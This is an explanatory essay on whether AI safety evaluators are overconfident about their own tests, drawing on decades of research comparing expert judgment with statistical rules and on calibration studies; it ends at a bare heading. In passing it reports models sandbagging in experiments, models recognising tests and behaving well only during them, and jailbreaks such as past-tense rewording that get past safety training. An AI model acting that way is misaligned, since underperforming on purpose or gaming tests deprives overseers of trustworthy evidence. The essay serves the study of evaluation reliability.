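# How Well Safety Experts Can Judge the Reliability of Their Own AI Evaluations

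## What safety evaluations predict and how their reliability is judged

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers and outside bodies run on an AI model, usually before its public release, to find out whether it could cause serious harm. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The outside testers include government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether and how to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on advanced AI and its risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

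A test result is useful for what it implies about later use. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares this to university admissions, where universities look at exam scores because they expect them to predict how a student will do once enrolled. A developer that declares a model fit for release is likewise predicting how it will handle future requests. Evaluators make such predictions with varying confidence, and one who is right most of the time can still be far too confident.

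### The evidence behind a release decision

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best through prompting, tools and extra training, which they call elicitation. In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. The implied prediction is that someone who had the model and knew how to use it could get far into a real network of similar design. If the model had failed, it would have been much harder to support the prediction that nobody could get it to carry out such an attack. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that tests can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. AISI has also found that measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on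 how much computing power an AI agent may use, so a model may fail because the cap was too low.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model behave badly. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems and produces universal jailbreaks, which are all-purpose inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Finding such an attack predicts that outsiders with similar skill could do the same. Bengio and colleagues warn against concluding from an unsuccessful search that attackers will also fail, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little time or access. The outcome also depends on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model had tools. Grey and Segerie class red-teaming as a technique, which is fair because the same exercise can expose an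 ability or a tendency to behave badly.

Behavioral evaluations test what a model tends to do. Many specialists call them propensity evaluations, the term used in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A simple example is AISI's RealityTest, from June 2026, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers five languages, in text and speech, with questions modeled on how real users probe. The prediction is that the share of honest answers in ordinary conversation should be close to the share in the test. One honest answer is almost no evidence of a tendency, although one success can establish an ability, so the test questions have to resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*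 (Carroll, 2026) finds that most pre-release tests give limited evidence of how often bad behavior will occur, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative of real use and are easy for a model to recognize as tests.

In a judgment-based risk assessment, people weigh the evidence without a fixed rule and reach a verdict. Several developers did this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that they released new models with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This verdict implies that the chance of such help is too large to ignore, but doesn't specify how large. That makes it hard to check as a prediction, because almost any later outcome is compatible with it.

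### Accuracy and believed accuracy

A method's accuracy is how often its predictions come true, and its believed accuracy is how often the evaluators think they do. If a red team misses a third of the serious vulnerabilities and tells the company's board that it misses about that many, its method is mediocre but it understands the method's accuracy very well. Whether evaluators deserve their confidence depends on the gap between the two figures, and a better test doesn't necessarily narrow that gap.

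An invented example shows why the gap can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose 100 models pass a safety test, but some have a dangerous flaw that the test missed. A release committee pays for close monitoring whenever the evaluators put the chance of a hidden flaw above 1%. Monitoring catches nine in ten flaws before they do any harm.

| Test and how its evaluators describe it | Flawed models among the 100 | Chance of a flaw the evaluators state | Monitoring? | Flaws that go on to do harm |
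|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test, honestly described | 10 | 10% | Yes | 1 |
| Better test, oversold | 4 | 0.5% | No | 4 |
| Better test, honestly described | 4 | 4% | Yes | 0.4 on average |

The better test lets through fewer than half as many flawed models but leads to four times as much harm, because its evaluators persuaded the committee not to take a precaution. The example depends on a precaution being available and on the committee listening to its evaluators. If the committee could do nothing useful with an honest estimate of 10%, the better test would lead to less harm however its evaluators described it.

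### Repeatable results and valid ones

Repeatability is one likely source of unearned confidence. A team that reruns a test and gets the same score feels surer of it, but a repeatable score only shows that the test measures something consistently. Predictive validity, a term Burden takes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is how closely a result tracks the later outcome it is supposed to forecast.

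A test can give consistent scores that don't predict how a system will perform on other tasks. Burden describes a test of whether a system can tell if a film review is favorable. A system without this skill could identify the film, look up its average rating online, and answer "favorable" whenever the rating is high. It might do quite well and would get much the same score every time, but the score would be useless for predicting how the system handles, say, complaints to a bank.

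*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether it picks from multiple-choice options or writes its own answers. A laboratory could repeat either version of a test and get consistent results. But people rarely give chatbots multiple-choice options, so consistent results on that version are weak evidence of how safely a model behaves in ordinary use.

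The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show reproducibility and, separately, external validity, which means that test results carry over to real conditions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring a model's behavior in deployment from a test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise, the test inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than its having learned to pass. Rerunning a test helps only with the first. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize claims of general reasoning ability that rest on sets of exam questions.

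### What is known about the gap between tests and the world

Bengio and colleagues write that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They call this problem the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it.

Many tests don't measure what they are named for. Models can use shortcuts to pick the right multiple-choice option, and some have trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

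Models can also score well on tests and still behave badly in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong test results.

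Finally, nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might fail. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training, and a tester who didn't think to try this would have missed the failure.

This is strong evidence that the tests are limited, but weaker evidence that evaluators are overconfident, because they may know about the evaluation gap and hedge accordingly. The field clearly knows about the gap in general. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work on AI measurement for the US government, list how well pre-release evaluations predict risk after release as an open question. They also write that some results are generalized beyond the test setting without justification, which suggests that evaluators don't always apply their general knowledge of the gap to particular claims.

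### False reassurance and false alarm

Evaluations can make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a model is in practice. When the use is an attack, such tests overestimate the danger. For example, a model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be little help to a beginner in a lab. Weak elicitation, sandbagging and searches that stop too soon have the opposite effect, making models look safer than they are. A single evaluation can contain both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

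False reassurance and false alarms do different kinds of harm. After false reassurance, a dangerous model reaches people without the safeguards it needed, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it. A false alarm holds back or restricts a useful product, and enough false alarms will lead decision-makers to ignore the next warning. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes caution in practice. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", to leave time for capability assessments, and released it to the public on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models over their cyber capabilities. Neither episode is known to have been a false alarm, but everyone without access had to wait,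 presumably including some professional network defenders, and they would have had to wait whether or not the worry was sound.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. For catastrophic risks, many people would accept a lot of false alarms to avoid one false reassurance, which can be reasonable. This preference should be applied when making the decision, not when estimating the risk. If an evaluator thinks the risk is 2% but reports 20% to be on the safe side, the number is useless to anyone who wants to weigh false alarms against false reassurance for themselves.

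### Calibration and resolution

The probabilities that evaluators state can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if events happen as often as the evaluators said they would, so about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance occur. They have resolution if evaluators gave different probabilities to cases that later turned out differently. Forecasters have formulas that score calibration and resolution separately.

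In a hypothetical set of 20 models, two later cause a serious incident. Ana gives every model a 10% chance of causing one. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the developer decide which model to hold back. Ben gives four models a 50% chance and the other 16 no chance, and both models that cause incidents are among his four. He is as well calibrated as Ana, and he has also narrowed the developer's search to four models. If Ben had given those four models a 90% chance each, he would have been badly overconfident, but anyone who had kept a record of his forecasts and their outcomes could learn to read his 90% as 50% without losing any information. Ana's forecasts can't be corrected this way because she gave every model the same chance. Overconfidence is therefore, in principle, one of an evaluator's more fixable faults, provided somebody keeps the record.

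### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence that evaluators overrate their methods would be predictions, recorded with probabilities before release, that came true less often than those probabilities implied. A single miss among a few predictions means little. If a team makes five independent predictions and is right to be 95% confident in each, at least one will still fail more than one time in five. If it makes 40 and eight fail, luck is a very poor explanation, because a team that really was right 95% of the time would do that badly less than one time in a hundred. It would also count against evaluators if their confidence stayed the same however little testing they had done, or if later, more thorough tests kept giving results outside the range they had called plausible.

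The same records could also show that evaluators judge their own reliability well. Predictions made with 95% confidence would come true about 95% of the time, and evaluators would be less confident when they had less time or poorer access. Some models would turn out worse than forecast and others better. The records might even show underconfidence, if events the evaluators called 60% likely happened about 90% of the time.

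Much of the evidence people cite about how well experts judge their own evaluations can't settle the question. A list of famous failures doesn't show overconfidence, because it leaves out the successes, and a team that claims to be right 90% of the time should be wrong in a tenth of its cases. A year without reported harm after a release doesn't prove anyone right either, since the harm may have been unlikely all along, or nobody may have been looking for it. And when a developer adds safeguards in response to a worrying result and no harm follows, the outcome looks the same whether the warning was correct or a false alarm.

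## How expert judgment compares with simple statistical rules

AI safety is too young to have long records of its experts' predictions and their outcomes. Psychology, medicine and criminal justice have such records, and researchers in those fields have compared experts with simple formulas that add up the facts of a case for about a century. The formulas are usually at least as accurate as the experts, though seldom much more accurate.

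### Meehl's question

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the accuracy of two ways to forecast an outcome from the facts of a case. Suppose a parole board has a prisoner's age, criminal record, test scores and interview notes. In clinical prediction, a term that covers experts in every profession, the board members weigh these facts in their heads. In statistical prediction, a rule fixed in advance and based on past outcomes turns the facts into a forecast, so two clerks who apply it to the same file get the same answer. The facts can include subjective material, such as an interviewer's impressions, as long as somebody records it as ratings.

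*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) restates Meehl's two conditions for a fair comparison between an expert and a statistical rule. The expert and the rule must have the same data, and researchers must test the rule on cases they did not use to build it. A formula fitted to 100 patients also fits chance patterns in their data, so it will look more accurate on them than on other patients.

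Researchers have often departed from the same-data condition by giving the experts more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In most of them, the experts had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for example, college counselors predicted the grades of first-year students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counselors also had several other tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

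The oldest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favored each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also made no prediction in a sizable share of the cases, while the tally gave one for every parolee.

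By 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. Meehl judged that the clinicians did better in one of them, but that study's statistics later turned out to be inflated. In all the others, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians.

### Goldberg's 861 profiles

Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, ran the best-known comparison of expert judgment with simple rules. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with varying experience judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. They worked from the patients' scores on the scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Meehl had collected these score profiles from seven hospitals and clinics. He chose this problem because clinicians believed it required reading the whole pattern of scores. If they were right, simply adding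 up scales should work badly.

Goldberg's rule adds the scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classes the patient as psychotic if the result reaches a cutoff. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl report that the judges averaged 62% correct, the best judge got 67%, and the rule got 70%. Neither the judges nor the rule did very well, since calling every patient neurotic would have been correct 53% of the time.

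*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the correlation between predictions and diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Over all 861 patients, the correlation was .44 for the rule, .39 for the best judge and .28 for the typical judge. At three of the seven hospitals the best judge beat the rule, and at one even the average judge did. But the best judge was a different person from hospital to hospital, and no hospital could have known beforehand which judge to trust.

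Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe follow-up work in which judges practiced on extra profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back, so they got immediate feedback. After about 4,000 practice judgments, none of them matched the rule's 70%. When researchers showed judges the rule's answer for each patient and let them decide when to follow it, the judges did a little better, but every one of them would have done better still by always following the rule.

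Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of pathologists is more favorable to experts, at least in part. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then almost always fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the nine feature ratings did. The pathologists could see things in the tissue that mattered, and any formula would have needed their observations, but they lost that information when they formed their overall ratings.

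### The size of the advantage

Grove and Meehl counted a study as a clear win for the formula or the experts only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, the formula won 64 of the 136 studies they reviewed, the experts won eight, and 64 were ties. The eight studies the experts won had no profession or subject in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the extra information the experts had. Across the studies, the experts' training and experience made little or no difference to how well they did.

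*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis of these studies, appeared four years later and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%, so the tally of 64 to eight is the result most favorable to formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had material from clinical interviews, which many of them would have considered their best evidence. A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies, limited to mental health practitioners, found statistical methods 13% more accurate in its most stringent sample.

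Hiring and university admissions are closer to everyday experience. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples in which experts and formulas had predicted the same people's performance. These are the average correlations with what happened:

| Outcome predicted | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
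|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic measures | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The last column estimates how well a formula would do if an employer or university fitted it once and then used it on new applicants, as Meehl's fresh-cases condition requires. By this estimate, the formula's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes but stays large for job performance. In one small study of 38 students, the experts did much better than the formula, with a correlation of .74 for faculty ratings and .54 for the formula.

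For a long time, the evidence about criminal offenders was weaker than the number of studies suggested. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews, found that two-thirds of the original studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89% had serious flaws. Many had used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert judgment. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore included only studies that compared the two directly, and registered their plan before they began. They found 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. Scores on risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, even after they allowed for bias in the studies.

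Experts tie with formulas about as often as they lose to them, and their losses are typically modest. It is more striking that experts rarely win clearly, since they usually had much more information than the formula. Few practitioners have changed their methods because of these findings. Kuncel and colleagues cite a survey in which only 2% of people who assess job candidates individually relied on purely mechanical methods.

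### Why simple rules do well

Consistency is a large part of the explanation. A psychologist who sees the same profile on two different days may well give two different answers, because of tiredness, boredom or the influence of the previous patient. Goldberg points out that this random error can only lower accuracy. A formula avoids it by always giving the same answer for the same profile.

Experts also tend to give some facts too much weight, particularly vivid ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' ratings correlated .27 with the seriousness of parolees' new crimes. A single yes-or-no fact about the offender correlated .45. Interviewers who knew that fact and still predicted less accurately were giving too much weight to less predictive information.

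The formula's advantage over experts depends surprisingly little on the exact weight it gives each fact. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that formulas with random weights could compete with expert judges, provided each fact counted in the right direction, and that equal weights did better still. One reason is that useful facts overlap. A student with good grades usually has good test scores too, so moving some weight from one to the other hardly changes which students rank highest. Another is that weights fitted to a small sample also reflect chance patterns in that sample, a problem equal weights avoid.

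Goldberg's rule, for example, weights its five scales equally. It reached .44, while the best possible weighting of all eleven scales reached .46. However, Goldberg had found those five scales by trying many formulas on patients whose diagnoses were known. With equal weights, a forecaster doesn't have to estimate how much each fact matters, but still has to know which facts matter and in which direction.

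Experts can sometimes supply the knowledge needed for a simple rule themselves. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman made a 30-item scale for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would benefit from electroshock therapy. Some items were as vague as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman set the weights by judgment after reading earlier studies. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale was right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right about 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

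#### A model of the judge

Goldberg's 1970 paper found, surprisingly, that a statistical model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. For each of 29 psychologists, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's verdicts on whether patients were psychotic from the patients' profiles. He didn't use any information about which patients were really psychotic to fit the formulas, yet 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time. This matters for any field where outcomes are hard to obtain, because such models can be built without them.

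Two equations show how this can happen:

*judge's accuracy* = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

*model's accuracy* = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula (one that multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results) predicts the outcome. Rₛ measures how well the judge's own formula, a linear formula fitted to their judgments, predicts those judgments. G measures how closely the two formulas agree. C measures how closely the judge's departures from their own formula match what the best formula misses about the outcome.

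For the typical judge in Goldberg's data, G was .68 and Rₑ was .46, which gives the model an accuracy of .31. Rₛ was .77, so the judge lost about .07 by not sticking to a formula. C was .08, so the judge's insight that the model lacked added back a little under .05. The model was still more accurate by nearly .03, because this insight did not fully offset the noise that came with it.

A gain of .03 is small, and averaging many judges removes noise better. When Goldberg averaged the verdicts of all 29 judges, accuracy rose from .28 to .35, and a model of the averaged verdicts did no better than the average. Random errors cancel when enough people judge the same case, but the mistakes they share remain in the average, and a model of their verdicts reproduces them.

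### Where experts hold their own

Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, and any sensible person would ignore its prediction.

People tend to make too many exceptions to statistical rules. Judges who were given Goldberg's rule and allowed to overrule it were wrong more often than right when they did so. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule a prediction that someone will go out, because it is easy to verify and almost certain to keep them at home. Most of the exceptions that experts make are harder to verify and less certain to change the outcome. Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts adjust a formula's result within limits and write down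 why, so that somebody can later check which kinds of exception were worth making.

Experts may also have a theory that lets them predict an event without precedent, which a rule based on past outcomes cannot do. Physics, for example, allowed engineers to land people on the Moon without data from previous landings. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this in their 1989 article, but they doubted that clinical psychology had either the well-supported theory or the accurate measurements that such predictions need.

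Expert judgment has done best in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons between doctors and statistical rules, across 13 conditions. In 78% of them the doctors and the rule missed a similar share of cases, and in 17% the rule missed more. In no comparison did the rule both miss fewer cases and clear more patients than the doctors. In one study of nearly 8,000 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, the doctors cleared 68% and a common scoring rule cleared 69%. With either method, about 3% of the cleared patients did have a clot.

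Some of the apparent differences between doctors and rules were differences in caution. In another study of patients with possible lung clots, a rule missed far fewer clots than the doctors did, but it cleared only 24% of patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

Most of these studies had weaknesses, but Sanders and colleagues think one common weakness probably favored the rules, so the doctors' results are hard to dismiss. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, however, the doctors had recorded their findings in a structured way before giving their opinion, so their judgment was partly structured, as it would be with a checklist.

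That combination has done well elsewhere too. With some violence risk tools, assessors rate a fixed list of risk factors and then use their own judgment to reach an overall rating. Chevalier (2017) compared these overall ratings with a plain total of the items in 69 samples. The measure was the chance that a person who went on to have the predicted outcome had received a higher rating than one who didn't. This chance was .701 for the assessors and .698 for the totals. When the two perform about equally well, there can be good reasons to prefer the assessor. For example, *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* notes that in treatment settings, the individual factors an assessor considers can help in planning how to manage the risk.

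Experts can also improve on a statistical model. Mellers and colleagues describe a method that combined human estimates with a statistical model to forecast whether clinical trials of vaccines and treatments would succeed. The combined method did better than the model alone.

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals with excellent intuitions. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to work out why they had such different opinions of experts, and largely agreed that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, whereas psychologists forecasting how a patient will be doing in five years meet neither but still feel confident.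 Emergency doctors whose patients go straight to a scanner are closer to firefighters, because the scan soon shows whether they were right. This may be part of why doctors did so well in the comparisons by Sanders and colleagues.

### How far this carries over to AI evaluation

Nobody could repeat Meehl's comparison of experts with formulas for the most important things AI evaluators predict, because there are almost no known outcomes to fit a formula to. Goldberg had 861 patients with known diagnoses. A developer might release a handful of major models in a year, and if someone uses one of them to plan an attack, the developer may never find out.

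Among fields with a research record, geopolitics is probably the closest to AI evaluation. Mellers and colleagues call it "algorithm-unfriendly". An analyst forecasting the Syrian civil war has only a few earlier civil wars to learn from, and they differ from one another. People may also still disagree about the outcome years later, such as whether an uneasy truce counts as the end of hostilities. Humans make most geopolitical forecasts because good statistical rules are hard to build, which isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The shortage of outcomes that makes rules hard to build also deprives experts of feedback, so an evaluator's gut feeling about catastrophic misuse deserves little trust under Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

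Other parts of the evaluator's job are much better suited to intuition. Someone who predicts a model's score on a set of programming tasks, or whether a particular jailbreak will work, can check the prediction the same day and repeat this hundreds of times. With that practice, they may become very good at it. The danger is that they and the people they advise will assume the skill extends to questions on which they have never had feedback.

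Rapid change is a more serious objection to formulas here than in hiring. When employers raise it, Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of managers' work have hardly changed in decades. They add that a linear formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a fact that used to count in someone's favor starts to count against them, which they say nobody has ever observed in hiring. Both points are weak for AI, because models differ greatly from one year to the next and such a reversal is easy to imagine. Suppose a formula treats a low rate of bad behavior in tests as a sign of safety. That is reasonable for a model that can't tell a test from real use. But if later models recognize tests and behave well only during them, the cleanest results might come from the models that are best at spotting tests, and these could be the more dangerous ones. Weighting all the factors equally wouldn't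 prevent this error, because the formula would still count good test results in a model's favor.

Experts can improve on a formula when they notice a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Clear evidence that a model knew it was being tested is a good example, since it can make an otherwise excellent score meaningless. An evaluator who notices such evidence should overrule the formula. But if it keeps turning up, it is no longer a rare exception, and it makes sense to measure it every time and include it in the formula.

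Rare outcomes are hard to predict, whether by expert judgment or by formula. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, a critique of a widely used checklist for predicting violence, points out that such tools produce many more false alarms than correct ones when the outcome is uncommon. If one model in 100 is dangerous, and an assessment flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, it will raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

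The findings that need no outcome data apply best to AI evaluation. Einhorn's study of pathologists is a reason to have specialists rate each part of the evidence separately (how good the elicitation was, how hard the red team searched, how closely the test resembled real use) and to keep those ratings, whatever the final verdict. A developer could then compare the verdict with a simple sum of the ratings, although whether it should ever let such a sum decide a release is a separate question. Einhorn could use survival times to find which features mattered, but an AI evaluator would have to rely on theory, which could be wrong.

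Averaging several independent verdicts takes little effort and probably helps more. In the forecasting tournaments that Mellers and colleagues describe, training forecasters, putting them in teams and grouping the best ones together all improved accuracy, and more than half of the improvement came from reducing random error. Picking out the best evaluator is hard without outcomes to check against. Goldberg found that agreement with the group was an unreliable guide to whose model was best, though in later forecasting research the people closest to the group's average were often among the top performers. Neither averaging nor picking the best evaluator helps if the whole group shares a mistaken belief, for example that a model's failure under weak elicitation shows it lacks an ability.

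A developer could measure the random error in evaluators' judgments without waiting for a catastrophe. It could give the same file of test results to several evaluators who don't confer, or to the same evaluator twice, a few months apart. If one evaluator puts the risk at 2% and another at 20%, they can't both be well informed. Close agreement would be less informative, since they could all be wrong.

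Kuncel and colleagues face a smaller version of the same problem with rare and highly complex jobs, where there are never enough people to fit a statistical formula. They propose that experts make specific, verifiable predictions about how each person will behave, so that evidence can build up across cases that are otherwise hard to compare. An AI evaluator might predict that outsiders will publish a universal jailbreak within three months of release, or that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations will contain a certain kind of bad answer. Neither prediction is about catastrophe, but evaluators could make dozens like them for every model.

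## How well experts know when they are right

An expert who often makes mistakes can still be useful if they know which of their judgments are likely to be wrong. A doctor who misdiagnoses three patients in ten does much less harm if she sends those three for a second opinion. So besides accuracy, it matters whether experts are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Psychologists have mostly studied this in clinicians, who tend to be more accurate when they are more confident, though the relationship is weak.

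### Confidence and accuracy among clinicians

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies from four decades, in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health, such as a diagnosis or a patient's risk of violence, and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was .15, with a plausible range of .06 to .24. At a correlation of .15, if clinicians were right half the time, about 57% of the more confident half of their judgments would be right, compared with about 43% of the rest. A hospital that sent only the less confident half for a second opinion would therefore miss more than two-fifths of the errors.

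Miller and colleagues consider this correlation stronger than scholars had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favored small studies with weak or negative results, so the true correlation may be a little higher. But it was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, which is discouraging for evaluation teams that assess one model after another.

A correlation also doesn't show whether people are overconfident. The psychologist Scott Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, imagines someone who is right 50% of the time when 70% confident, 60% when 80% confident and 70% when 90% confident. This person's confidence correlates perfectly with their accuracy but is always 20 points too high. A record of past forecasts can correct this kind of overconfidence.

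In Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment, which Plous describes, people grew more confident in their judgments as they read more of a case study, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read the case study, about a troubled man, in four parts. After each part they answered the same five-option questions about him. After the first part they got 26% right, slightly better than guessing, and on average thought they had a 33% chance of being right. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, and the psychologists did not differ significantly from the students.

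Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and note that confidence depends partly on how much evidence people have considered, whatever its quality. This could mislead AI evaluators too. If a model recognizes most of a team's 30 tests as tests, the team learns very little more from the last 20 about how the model will behave in use, but will probably feel much surer after 30 tests than after ten.

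Aiyer and colleagues found that clinicians' confidence was poorly matched to their accuracy at every level of experience, with underconfidence in some studies and overconfidence in others. Experienced clinicians did seem better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* reports on an experiment in which medical students, residents and faculty internists diagnosed difficult cases. The researchers counted confidence and correctness as aligned if a participant was right and thought so, or was wrong and suspected it. Faculty diagnosed more accurately than residents, but their confidence was aligned about as often, in 64% of cases compared with 63% for residents and 78% for students. Students may have scored higher because they were wrong more often and expected to be. Someone who was always wrong and always expected to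 be would get a perfect score on this measure.

### Hard questions and the dispute about them

Doctors' confidence falls too little when a case gets harder. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 118 general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. They got 55% of the easier diagnoses right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

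The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found that people making visual comparisons were overconfident when the comparison was hard and underconfident when it was easy, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. As the comparisons got harder, people's confidence also became a worse guide to which of their answers were right.

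Researchers have long disputed how much of the overconfidence they measure comes from their choice of questions. A doctor who always claims to be 70% sure will appear overconfident by 20 points on cases where she is right 50% of the time, and underconfident by 20 points on cases where she is right 90% of the time. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that overconfidence is largely an artifact of this choice, because researchers pick trickier questions than people normally meet. If so, it should disappear when researchers draw questions at random from a natural set, such as questions about all the large cities in a country.

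Researchers who tried this still found overconfidence, though they accepted that a biased choice of questions can create it. Plous also describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which participants made more than 10,000 everyday predictions about what people would do, and their confidence was roughly 10 to 15 points too high. Overconfidence is therefore probably real, but its size in any one study depends as much on the questions as on the people answering them.

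The ordinary work of AI evaluation selects for hard questions. Tests settle the easy ones, such as whether a new model can write a working sorting program. The questions that reach a release committee are the ones the tests left open, such as whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the testers elicited it poorly. Even if Gigerenzer were entirely right, a team whose confidence is well founded across all its questions could still be badly overconfident about the few that decide a release.

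Claims of near-certainty deserve particular suspicion. In an experiment that Plous describes, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. In other studies, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. Across nearly 15,000 of these judgments, the answer fell outside the range 32% of the time. Most of these people were not experts in the subject, so the figures can't be applied directly to evaluators. But having money at stake didn't fix the problem. When researchers offered people a real bet on their answers, most took it and would have lost money.

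### Why weather forecasters do better

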